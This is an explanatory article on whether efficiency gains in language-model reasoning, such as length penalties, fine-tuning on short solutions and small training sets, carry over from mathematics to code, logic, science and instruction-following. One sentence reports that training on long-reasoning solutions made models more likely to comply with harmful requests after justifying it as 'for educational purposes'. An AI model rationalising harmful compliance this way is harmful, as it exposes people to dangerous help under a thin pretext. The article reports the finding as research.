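# Whether efficiency gains developed on mathematics carry over to other reasoning tasks

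## Why efficient reasoning is developed and tested on mathematics

Research on efficient reasoning tries to get correct answers from language models with less computation. Most of its methods make a model write less before it answers, and some teach a model to reason from a small set of examples. Researchers develop and test these methods mainly on mathematics problems. People also use models for other work, such as code, planning, scientific questions and everyday advice, and savings measured on mathematics may or may not carry over to those tasks.

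### Tokens, chains of thought and what they cost

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It writes one token at a time, computing each from the question and everything it has written so far. The text it writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought. In this training, the model attempts a problem many times, and whatever led to correct final answers is strengthened. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, made the approach prominent.

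These chains can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per answer, according to OpenAI's guide for developers. Customers never see this text but pay for it at the same rate as the visible answer. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the model GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. With a question of 200 tokens, a chain of thought of 10,000 and an answer of 300, the question costs 0.2 cents, the reasoning 50 cents and the answer 1.5 cents. Halving the reasoning would cut the total from 51.7 cents to 26.7, saving $250,000 over a million such questions.

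Longer reasoning also makes users wait longer, because the model generates tokens one at a time. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) add that the computation needed to look back over earlier text grows with the square of the text's length, and the memory needed to hold it grows in proportion to the length. Some of the text is plainly unnecessary. When they asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, what 1+1 is, it wrote more than a page before settling on the answer. Researchers call this overthinking. Careless shortening risks underthinking, which is too little reasoning on a hard question.

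The cost of reasoning may matter less over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that developers pay for training once and for reasoning at every use, but argues that the price of any fixed level of ability falls fast. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the total cost fell roughly threefold over those eight months. This example covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show how fast the cost of other work has been falling.

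### Why mathematics

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and a training run produces far more attempts than people could grade. Answers to mathematics problems are easy to grade automatically. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* that the vast majority of such work trains and tests models only on mathematics and code. They assembled training problems from six fields. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one, allowing for differences in notation. For code, it runs the model's program on test cases. Science answers are often open-ended, so they needed a second language model to judge whether an answer matched the reference, and they describe that judge as noisier.

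Usable problems are also more plentiful in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues started with about 162,000 mathematics problems and kept 54,000 after removing duplicates, faulty items and questions of unsuitable difficulty. They kept 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, partly because noisier marking led them to filter more strictly. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also attributes the field's concentration on mathematics and code to plentiful data and easy checking.

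Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Large Reasoning Models*, suggest that researchers also focus on mathematics because its answers are rarely urgent. A slow model is tolerable there, but not in robot control, trading or driving. However, shorter reasoning would be most useful in these time-sensitive tasks.

Even within mathematics, the training uses only certain kinds of problem. Arora and Zanette excluded proofs and all other questions without a numerical answer that a program could read. Their models practised on 3,200 problems that each had a single number as the answer.

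Testing, like training, has concentrated on mathematics. In *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhu and Li (2025) list the test sets used for 39 methods that train models toward shorter or more adaptive reasoning. For 24 of the 39, they list only mathematics tests. That count somewhat overstates the focus on mathematics because the list is incomplete. It includes only three mathematics tests for Arora and Zanette, who also ran a commonsense test and a set of logical-deduction puzzles.

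Nine test sets recur in this literature.

| Test set | What it contains | How a program marks it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Compares the final number |
| MATH500 | 500 harder problems, at the level of school competitions | Compares the final number or formula |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 30 competition problems a year | Compares a whole number |
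| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Multiple choice |
| LiveCodeBench | Problems from programming contests | Runs the code on test cases |
| MMLU | Exam questions across 57 subjects, law and medicine among them | Multiple choice |
| LogiQA | Short passages with a question about what follows from them | Multiple choice |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions about everyday knowledge | Multiple choice |
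| IFEval | Writing tasks with explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count | Checks whether the text obeys them |

Programs can mark all nine tests, so easy checking alone cannot explain why so many researchers use only those in the first three rows. Habit and the wish to compare new methods with earlier ones on the same tests probably contribute. It is also unclear which tests count as mathematics. Liu and colleagues classify GPQA as mathematical reasoning, and a physics question in it may be mostly calculation. A method that holds up on GPQA has therefore generalized less far beyond its training material than one that holds up on LogiQA.

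### How researchers shorten reasoning

The easiest way to shorten a model's reasoning is to tell it in the prompt to be brief or to stay within a limit, which requires no training. It is less clear whether reasoning models follow such instructions. Arora and Zanette found that distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate the output of a larger one, could not keep to a stated number of tokens. Zhu and Li cite work in which models trained by imitation did follow instructions to think concisely, while models trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning after being told to skip to the answer. The findings on imitation-trained models appear to conflict, perhaps only because one instruction set a token count and the other asked for brevity.

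Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a fixed set of written solutions. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) take these solutions from the model's own attempts and keep only those that are correct and short. They report reasoning chains up to 80% shorter without losing accuracy. The training is called on-policy because the text comes from the model being trained, not from another model or an older set of solutions.

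Researchers also create short solutions by editing finished reasoning. They delete the steps, or even single tokens, that a program or a second model rates as redundant, and train on what remains. *Hint Tuning* (2026) objects that the weaker model being trained may need a step that a strong editing model rates as redundant. The same problem seems to apply when the task changes. Rechecking an earlier condition may waste tokens in an algebra exercise but be essential to solving a logic puzzle.

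Some methods switch the chain of thought on or off, so that the model answers easy questions directly and reasons at length only on hard ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cites AdaptThink as an example. OpenAI offers a manual version, an effort setting that runs from "none" to "max", although several of its newest models don't accept "none". Automatic switching will work on a new kind of task only if the model can still tell which questions are easy, and it may have learned to do this on school mathematics.

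*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) groups the field in much the same way and adds reinforcement learning with a length penalty, which is probably the most studied family of methods.

### The length penalty

In its generic form the reward for an attempt is

reward = *C* − α × *L*

where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the length, and α sets the price of length. Measure *L* in thousands of tokens and let α be 0.05. A correct answer in 2,000 tokens then earns 0.9, and a correct answer in 8,000 tokens earns 0.6. Training pushes the model toward the shorter one. Put differently, another thousand tokens of reasoning pay off only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 points (percentage points).

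The simple formula goes wrong on hard problems. A correct answer that took 22,000 tokens earns −0.1, while a wrong one after 1,000 tokens earns −0.05, so giving up early beats solving the problem. Arora and Zanette avoid this with a different form:

reward = *C* × (1 − α × *f*)

Here *f* lies between 0 and 1 and measures the answer's length relative to the model's other correct answers to the same question. It is calculated by subtracting the average length of those answers from the answer's length, dividing by the standard deviation and applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to that range. With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.90, one a standard deviation longer scores about 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter scores about 0.95. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, so a correct answer always scores higher because α stays below 1.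 Since lengths are compared only within the same question, a problem that needs 20,000 tokens is not penalized relative to one that needs 500.

The effect of a length penalty depends on how the training program scales rewards. Many reinforcement-learning programs divide the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. When every attempt at a question is correct, the rewards differ only through length, and the division cancels α, which sets the size of the penalty. Arora and Zanette show that the pressure to shorten responses is then the same however small a penalty the researcher chose. In their experiment, accuracy fell sharply with this rescaling, and they left it out.

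After a short training run at α = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's chains on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to about 2,600, with an accuracy loss of 2.2%. At α = 0.2, the same model wrote 83% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 27% fewer on AIME. This may be because reasoning models waste more tokens on easy questions, which leaves more to cut. The size of a token saving thus does not carry over even from grade-school to competition mathematics, so comparisons between mathematics and, say, commonsense questions have to account for difficulty as well as subject.

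### How far shortening can go

Reasoning can be shortened, up to a point, without making answers worse. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models repeatedly under different length controls and plotted each version's accuracy against its average output length. One control, ALP, applies a penalty that grows with output length and with the model's success rate on the problem, so it penalizes length more heavily on easier problems.

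In many of the settings, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version with a penalty scored 24.7% at around 6,600 tokens and the version without one scored 19.5% at over 12,000. Two programming tests showed the same pattern for the one model tried on them. The pattern also held when the length limit was doubled to 64,000 tokens, which suggests that the long answers weren't failing merely because they were cut off.

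The explanation is based on sampling each AIME problem 64 times. As outputs grew longer, the most frequent answer to a problem was correct more often, but a growing share of the individual answers differed from it. Beyond the length at which accuracy peaks, the second effect outweighs the first. The best length therefore also depends on how the answers are used, and someone who takes a majority vote over many attempts may want longer reasoning than someone who takes the first answer.

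Some results do not fit the curve. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy was still rising at the greatest lengths for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these models may not have reached their peak. On Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised version. All three models are small by current standards, and the evidence covers only mathematics and code.

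Whether efficiency gains carry over depends on the reasoning length at which accuracy peaks for each task. If a model overthinks in mathematics, a penalty can bring it closer to its best length there and perhaps raise its score. The same brevity may leave its reasoning too short on a task where it was not overthinking. A researcher who tunes α on mathematics chooses a tradeoff between tokens and accuracy that is not guaranteed to hold on other tasks.

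### Three questions about carrying over

A method can generalise to another task in its accuracy, in its token saving, or in both together. Suppose a method halves the tokens a model writes on mathematics without changing its accuracy there. Suppose also that, before training, the model solves 80% of a set of logic puzzles and writes 6,000 tokens per puzzle. After training, four broad outcomes are possible on the puzzles.

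| Puzzles solved | Tokens per puzzle | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,000 | Accuracy and saving |
| 80% | 6,000 | Accuracy only |
| 65% | 3,000 | Saving only |
| 65% | 6,000 | Neither |

If a model stays accurate on logic puzzles but its reasoning there gets no shorter, the training was harmless but useless for puzzles. This could happen if the model learned to drop a habit specific to mathematics, such as redoing its arithmetic, that it never had on logic puzzles. Shorter reasoning with lower accuracy is more dangerous, because it looks like a complete success to anyone who measures only length. If accuracy falls and the reasoning gets no shorter, the training has made the model worse at puzzles without making it more efficient at them.

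The third question needs its own answer because the answers to the first two often come from different tasks or different penalty strengths. Suppose the method keeps its accuracy on logic puzzles but saves no tokens, while on commonsense questions it halves the tokens and loses 15 points of accuracy. The average across the two tasks is a 25% saving for a loss of 7.5 points, which describes neither task. Combining results from different penalty strengths can mislead in the same way, because a low α may preserve accuracy and a high α may save tokens without any single trained model doing both.

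## Whether higher mathematics scores carry over to other tasks

Most methods for shortening reasoning involve further training on mathematics problems. This training can change a model's accuracy on other tasks even when it does not encourage shorter reasoning, so researchers need to know the size of that effect before they can attribute a change in accuracy to the shortening.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models on twelve benchmarks, then trained one model in different ways on the same problems. Four of the benchmarks test mathematics. Another four test what they call "other reasoning": GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for health-care specialists). They call the last four "non-reasoning": IFEval, CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about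 time) and HaluEval (distinguishing facts from invented content).

### The audit of published models

Huan and colleagues report how far the gains carried over for 15 of the models, averaging each model's relative changes in score within each group of tests. Of the nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, eight improved on other reasoning tests, but all nine did worse on non-reasoning tests than the models they started from. All six models trained by reinforcement learning improved on other reasoning tests, and five improved on non-reasoning tests.

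However, seven of the nine fine-tuned models could already follow instructions before fine-tuning, while all six models trained with reinforcement learning began as base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. Qwen2.5-7B scores 80.0% on IFEval in its instruction-trained form and 47.4% as a base model, so the fine-tuned models had more instruction-following ability to lose. This difference can't fully explain their decline, because the two fine-tuned models that began as base models also got worse.

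### The same problems, different training

The controlled study removes that difference. Huan and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One version was trained by reinforcement learning. The other two learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. These solutions included a long chain of thought for one version ("think") but not for the other ("no-think").

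| Test (% correct) | Before training | Fine-tuned, think | Fine-tuned, no-think | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
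| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The "think" model and the model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) improved by similar amounts on AIME and MATH500. On code, the "think" model lost 7.8 points and the RL model gained 10.9. The gap was widest on the non-reasoning tests, where the "think" model lost 26.9 points on IFEval and nearly all of its score on HaluEval, while the RL model gained slightly on both.

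### The Transferability Index

To express transfer as one number, Huan and colleagues first calculate a relative gain for each group of tests:

gain = average over the group's tests of (score after − score before) / score before

The Transferability Index is the relative gain on a non-mathematics group divided by the relative gain on mathematics, times 100. An index of 50 means that the group's scores rose half as much, in relative terms, as mathematics scores did. A negative index means that the group's scores fell.

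For the reinforcement-learned model, the relative gain is 176% on mathematics and 148% on other reasoning, which gives an index of 83.9, but the paper reports 79.6. For the "think" model, the scores give 85.7, but the paper reports 68.6, which is that model's ACPBench score and may be a copying error. With both figures corrected, the fine-tuned model is slightly ahead on other reasoning. Two of the paper's average scores for that group are also wrong. The reinforcement-learned model's four scores average 51.0, not 60.0, and the "no-think" model's average 44.1, not 45.2.

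The index for other reasoning depends almost entirely on ACPBench, where one model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%. The same model's 15-point rise on GPQA is a relative gain of 35%.

| Model | Gain on mathematics | Gain on other reasoning | Index from the scores | Gain on other reasoning without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, think | 157% | 135% | 85.7 | −1% |
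| Fine-tuned, no-think | 18% | 134% | 741.5 | −4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 176% | 148% | 83.9 | 26% |

The starting score of 10.7 on ACPBench is suspiciously low, because the questions were multiple choice and random guessing among four options would score about 25%. The base model probably often failed to give its answer in the form the marking program expected, and all three kinds of training fixed this. If so, the jump is weak evidence of better planning. Without ACPBench, the case for reinforcement learning on other reasoning is stronger, because reinforcement learning raised scores by about a quarter while fine-tuning produced no gain on average.

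The table also shows a second weakness of the index, which is that dividing by a small gain in mathematics inflates the result. The "no-think" model has by far the highest index because it improved least in mathematics. Small starting scores also inflate the index in the audit. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL has an index of 104.5 for non-reasoning tasks, which indicates excellent transfer, but its average score on them fell slightly. It gained one point each on CoQA and HaluEval, where it had started at 0.3% and 1.1%, and lost 0.5 points on MC-TACO and 1.8 on IFEval.

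The contrast between the two models is more robust on non-reasoning tasks. Without CoQA, the relative gain of the model trained with reinforcement learning shrinks from 52% to 8% on these tasks, but the "think" model still loses 59%.

### How much of the loss comes from the scoring

Some of that loss may not reflect lost ability. Qwen's own finished version of Qwen3-14B can answer with or without a visible chain of thought. In Huan and colleagues' tests, it scored 90.5% on IFEval without one and 42.9% with one. On HaluEval, it scored 70.7% without one and 5.5% with one. Both modes use the same weights, so the model had not lost the ability to follow instructions. The scoring probably counted the reasoning text as part of the answer, or the model reached its output limit before answering. The "think" model's 42.3% on IFEval is close to the finished model's 42.9% in thinking mode.

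One example shows both a scoring problem and a real failure. The prompt asks for a resignation email and tells the model to repeat the request before writing anything else. The model trained with reinforcement learning does so and then writes the email. The fine-tuned model opens with "Okay, so I need to write an email", which breaks the rule, then repeats itself for more than 3,000 tokens without finishing an email. A fairer scoring program would not penalize the opening, but the response would still fail because it contains no finished email.

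Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, removed the thinking text before marking IFEval. They trained the same base model with one pass over 20,000 mathematics solutions, and its score fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. This loss is much smaller than 26.9 points, although their training data and schedule also differed. Visible reasoning doesn't obviously explain the "no-think" model's IFEval loss, which was just as large, because that model learned from solutions without a long chain of thought. It may have written out worked solutions where the tests required only an answer, or it may have become worse at following instructions.

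### How far the models drifted

Huan and colleagues attribute the losses to drift, meaning that fine-tuning moved the model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning did. One of their measures is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two models' probabilities for the next token. Its standard form sums *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the first and second models give to a token. It is zero when the models agree completely. If the first model favours one of two words 90 to 10 and the second is evenly split between them, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the first model favours that word only 60 to 40, the divergence is about 0.02.

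The "no-think" model's divergence from the base model was 0.372 on MATH500 and 0.283 on IFEval, compared with 0.084 and 0.019 for the reinforcement-learned model. The second measure, token rank shift, is based on where each token in a trained model's text ranks in the base model's list of likely next tokens. On average, the reinforcement-learned model's tokens ranked about one place lower in that list, and the "no-think" model's tokens ranked 10.6 places lower.

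On a short algebra puzzle, 15 tokens shifted in the reinforcement-learned model's answer and 390 in the fine-tuned model's, partly because the fine-tuned model's answer was longer. The fine-tuned model had learned to overthink by imitating long solutions. After finding the right answer, it looked for a mistake and solved the puzzle several more times, and its shifted tokens included "Wait" and "Alternatively".

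But drift does not predict the losses very well. Huan and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal activations moved, by reducing them to two dimensions and comparing the centres before and after training. On non-reasoning tasks, the activations moved 38.2 units in the "think" model and 36.9 in the reinforcement-learned model. The "think" model lost more than half its average score on those tasks while the other improved, so the direction of the shift seems to matter more than its size.

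### Whether the training method is the cause

The reinforcement-learned model differed from the fine-tuned models in more than its training signal. It trained on text it had just written, while they imitated another model's text. A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, listed at the ICML conference in 2026, identifies training on the model's own text (on-policy training) as the key mechanism behind cross-domain transfer, whether the model learns from a reward or by imitating solutions. If that is right, making a model's reasoning more efficient by fine-tuning it on its own short correct answers, as Zhao and colleagues do, should do relatively little harm to its performance on other tasks.

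Other experiments suggest that on-policy training helps transfer but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned only on solutions from another model. They first reproduced the weak transfer from a short run, then kept going for eight passes over the same data. Scores on several other tasks fell, then rose above their starting level. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% before training to 55.1% at the end, GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3%, HaluEval from 54.7% to 72.8% and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%. Huan and colleagues had stopped after one and a half passes, so they may have measured their fine-tuned models when scores were near their lowest.

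Answer length rose sharply early in training, when accuracy was lowest, and fell as accuracy recovered. An undertrained model can therefore give answers that are both inaccurate and needlessly long, and more of the same training can fix both problems without a length penalty. The recovery depends on the model, though. At 1.7 billion parameters, gains were marginal or negative on every test even late in training. Training on long-reasoning solutions also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after justifying it in their reasoning with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

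Ren and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning using the same questions and the same number of updates, though not equal computation, and found that fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise argues that fine-tuning can match or exceed reinforcement learning when the data are suitable. In contrast, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a more even mix of skills than fine-tuning did, but brought only limited gains outside mathematics.

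Gains from reinforcement learning don't carry over reliably either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Huan and colleagues' problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On BoxNet, which the base models rarely solve, Qwen's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% while Gemma's fell. Fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3-32B made Gemma worse at every task outside mathematics and hurt Qwen less, perhaps because the solutions came from a model in Qwen's own family.

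They explain this with a simplified model in which an answer has two stages: choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Training on mathematics shifts the choice toward strategies that work on mathematics and are associated with similar-looking questions. In the limiting case, the model keeps only the favoured strategies, in their original proportions:

chance of a valid strategy after training = *P*(favoured and valid) / *P*(favoured)

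Both probabilities on the right are those of the model before training. Suppose that on a logic puzzle this model chooses algebra 40% of the time, case-by-case checking 20%, exhaustive listing 30% and guessing 10%. Suppose also that mathematics training leaves only algebra and checking, still in a 2:1 ratio. If checking and listing both solve the puzzle, the chance of choosing a valid method falls from 50% to 33%. On a task that only algebra solves, it rises from 40% to 67%. A base model with different starting probabilities would get different results from the same training, as Gemma and Qwen did.

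The theory makes strong assumptions, including that all tasks share a fixed list of strategies. Some direct evidence supports the narrowing. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after Qwen's reinforcement learning. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts, so training did more than remove some of the strategies seen in those attempts.

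### Which fields respond to mathematics training

Averages across "other reasoning" also hide large differences between fields. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (a different group from Cheng and Huang's) trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on 3,000 problems from one field at a time, drawn from Guru, their collection of problems in six fields. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily with training in another field, while performance in logic, interpreting tables and predicting a program's output improved mainly with training in the same field. They suggest this is because base models have already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice brings out those abilities.

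They also compared finished models. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, while their own 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.9%. On Zebra Puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 0.5% and their model scored 45.2%. Their model had an advantage because it had been trained on such puzzles, but Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B clearly could not solve them reliably despite its higher AIME score.

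In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, with 5,000 problems per field. Their logic problems involve islanders who always lie or always tell the truth.

| Test | Gain from mathematics training (points) | Gain from training on the test's own field (points) | Mathematics gain as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | 9.0 | 27.3 | 33% |
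| Logic | 9.0 | 76.6 | 12% |
| Puzzles | 3.8 | 26.7 | 14% |

Mathematics training thus added as many points in logic as in science, although Yang and colleagues describe logic as largely insensitive to training in other fields. The two differ in how much the model could have learned from training in the field itself. Even the science gain is doubtful, because it took the model from 10.7% to 19.6% on a test with four options per question, still below the 25% expected from random guessing. The model may mostly have been learning how to present an answer. In the opposite direction, training on logic raised the MATH500 score by 24.2 points, nearly as much as the 25.7 points from training on mathematics. Because almost any training raises mathematics scores, a higher score is poor evidence of broad improvement.

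The order of training also mattered. A model that had learned science scored 38.3% on GPQA, and further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. With mathematics first and science second, it scored 40.8%. Developers follow the first of these orders when they train a finished general model on mathematics to shorten its reasoning. The drop to 25.4% occurred even though the training was on-policy, meaning that the model learned from text it had generated itself.

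Harder problems can also make transfer worse. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the score on AIME 2024 rose by 5.9 points, but the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell by 9.2. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent result: training on a single field produces large gains on similar tasks, but the gains can vanish on tasks with a different pattern of reasoning.

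In the Guru experiments, reinforcement learning without a length penalty made answers longer when the training problems were mathematics or science, and shorter when they were code, logic or tables. This suggests that a penalty tuned on mathematics counteracts a growth in length that does not occur in some other fields. Models trained with such penalties therefore need to be tested separately on other tasks.

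### Learning from fewer mathematics problems

Savings in training data raise the same question as savings in tokens. Two well-known small collections are LIMO, with about 800 mathematics problems, and s1K, with 1,000 problems, mostly mathematics. Huan and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on each collection, along with OpenThinker2, which was trained on about a million examples, including code. All three 32-billion-parameter versions started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

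| Test (% correct) | Before training | LIMO-32B | S1.1-32B (s1K) | OpenThinker2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 56.7 | 59.0 | 76.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 40.4 | 62.3 | 59.9 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 49.0 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 71.6 |
| ACPBench | 72.1 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 83.2 |
| IFEval | 79.1 | 75.9 | 52.8 | 45.5 |
| HaluEval | 77.5 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 59.6 |

The data saving carried over well to science, where LIMO's few hundred problems produced almost as large a gain as OpenThinker2's million examples. On code they produced less than half the gain, which is unsurprising because OpenThinker2 was also trained on code. LIMO also lowered IFEval and HaluEval scores the least. A small data set does not guarantee this, since s1K is nearly as small and lowered both scores by 26 points, though the scoring of visible reasoning may explain part of those losses.

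With a smaller model, the gain in mathematics from a small training set did not carry over to other tasks. S1.1-7B, trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the thousand examples in s1K, improved from 12.0% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, but fell from 32.9% to 10.7% on LiveCodeBench and from 57.5% to 36.7% on ACPBench. OpenThinker2-7B, which started from the same model but was trained on far more data, improved on both. A thousand examples may be too few to teach a small model, though enough to draw out what a large model already knows.

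Ren and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because only the amount and repetition of data changed. With the number and size of updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 mathematics solutions beat one pass over 20,000 on every reasoning test, including GPQA-Diamond (59.9% to 46.8%). They then compared the small set with eight passes over all 20,000, using larger batches. The small set kept 92% of the full set's gain on AIME 2024, 82% on GPQA-Diamond and 81% on LiveCodeBench. On IFEval, the full set raised the model's score by 4.7 points, while the small set lowered it by 0.8. Judging the small set by its mathematics scores would therefore underestimate how much worse it does than the full set on other tasks.

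The steps in the training solutions can matter more than their subject. Ren and colleagues also trained the model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, using long solutions full of failed attempts and checks. GPQA-Diamond rose by 8.9 points and LiveCodeBench by 6.3, even though the game involves no science or programming. Both scores fell when they used short human-written solutions of mixed quality to their usual mathematics problems. Keeping only the final explanations from their good solutions, without the chain of thought, gave the best IFEval score, 71.7%, but cut the AIME 2024 score from 66.0% to 17.0%. The backtracking and checking that a compression method might delete as waste could therefore be part of what carries over.

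Researchers have raised mathematics scores by reinforcement learning on a single problem. Cheng, Hao and colleagues note that such effects are often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families, which fits the idea that the training draws out abilities the model already has. So training on one mathematics problem is unlikely to help much with Zebra Puzzles, on which models scored close to zero even after training on thousands of mathematics problems.

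## Five token-saving methods retested outside mathematics

In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran five token-saving methods through the same tests in mathematics and other fields. The team, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, used publicly released models without retraining them. Two team members had also created L1, one of the five methods, so the retest is not fully independent, although L1 did badly.

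### What the benchmark contains

OptimalThinkingBench has an easy half, which tests for overthinking, and a hard half, which tests for underthinking. To build the easy half, Aggarwal and colleagues had the language model Llama-4-Maverick write simple questions with answers in 72 fields, from law and history to veterinary medicine. The answer could be a number, a choice from a list, a short phrase or a longer passage. The same model then answered each question eight times, and the team kept the question only if all eight answers matched the original one. Llama-4-Maverick does not write a long chain of thought, so a question it gets right all eight times should not need one.

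This left 1,327 general questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. The team added 133 of the easiest problems from MATH, the source of MATH500. Llama-4-Maverick wrote, filtered and marked the general questions, so a mistake it makes consistently could end up as an official answer.

The hard half includes 11 of 100 task types from Reasoning Gym, a public collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. These are the types on which a small model with a long chain of thought, Qwen3-1.7B, clearly beat a far larger model without one, Qwen3-235B-A22B. They include finding the shortest way through a maze, swapping knights on a chessboard, solving positions in the game of Go and drawing conclusions from premises. Each type contributes 50 questions. Another 60 problems come from two mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (the Harvard–MIT Mathematics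 Tournament).

The team dropped 89 task types because long reasoning did not help enough on them, so any method that shortens reasoning will probably show larger losses on the remaining 11 than it would on ordinary tasks.

Aggarwal and colleagues also report results for the "non-math" part of the benchmark, which consists of the 1,327 general questions and the 550 puzzles. The label is loose, because four of the 11 puzzle types are at least partly mathematical (simplifying fractions, arithmetic on binary numbers, advanced geometry, and combining four numbers to make 24). It may have been chosen because the competition problems were added later. An abstract of *OptimalThinkingBench* listed at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 mentions only the 72 fields and the 11 puzzle types.

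### How the scores work

On easy questions, a model should be right without much reasoning. Overthinking-adjusted accuracy (OAA) sets a threshold of *t* tokens:

OAA at *t* = questions answered correctly with fewer than *t* thinking tokens / all questions

Thinking tokens are the output tokens that the model marks as reasoning. Because any single threshold would be arbitrary, the final score averages OAA over all thresholds from 0 to 1,000. A correct answer after *k* thinking tokens therefore scores 1 − *k*/1,000, or 0 if *k* is more than 1,000. Suppose a model answers one question correctly with no thinking, a second correctly after 200 tokens, a third correctly after 1,500 and a fourth incorrectly after 100. Its plain accuracy is 75%, but its adjusted score is (1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0)/4, or 45%.

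On hard tasks, the score is plain accuracy. The F1 score then combines the two halves:

F1 = 2 × easy score × hard score / (easy score + hard score)

The team combined the easy-half and hard-half scores with F1 because it stays closer to the lower score than an ordinary average does. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought, is an example. With long reasoning, it scores 16.3 on the easy half and 47.7 on the hard half; without it, 95.8 and 14.0. The ordinary averages, 32.0 and 54.9, would make the version without long reasoning look much better, even though it fails most hard problems. The F1 scores are nearly equal, at 24.3 and 24.5.

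Mathematics supplies half of each headline figure, although it makes up less than a tenth of the questions. Accuracy on the hard half is the mean of the puzzle score and the mathematics competition score, so one competition problem counts about as much as nine puzzles. The published averages for the easy half are consistent with the same equal weighting.

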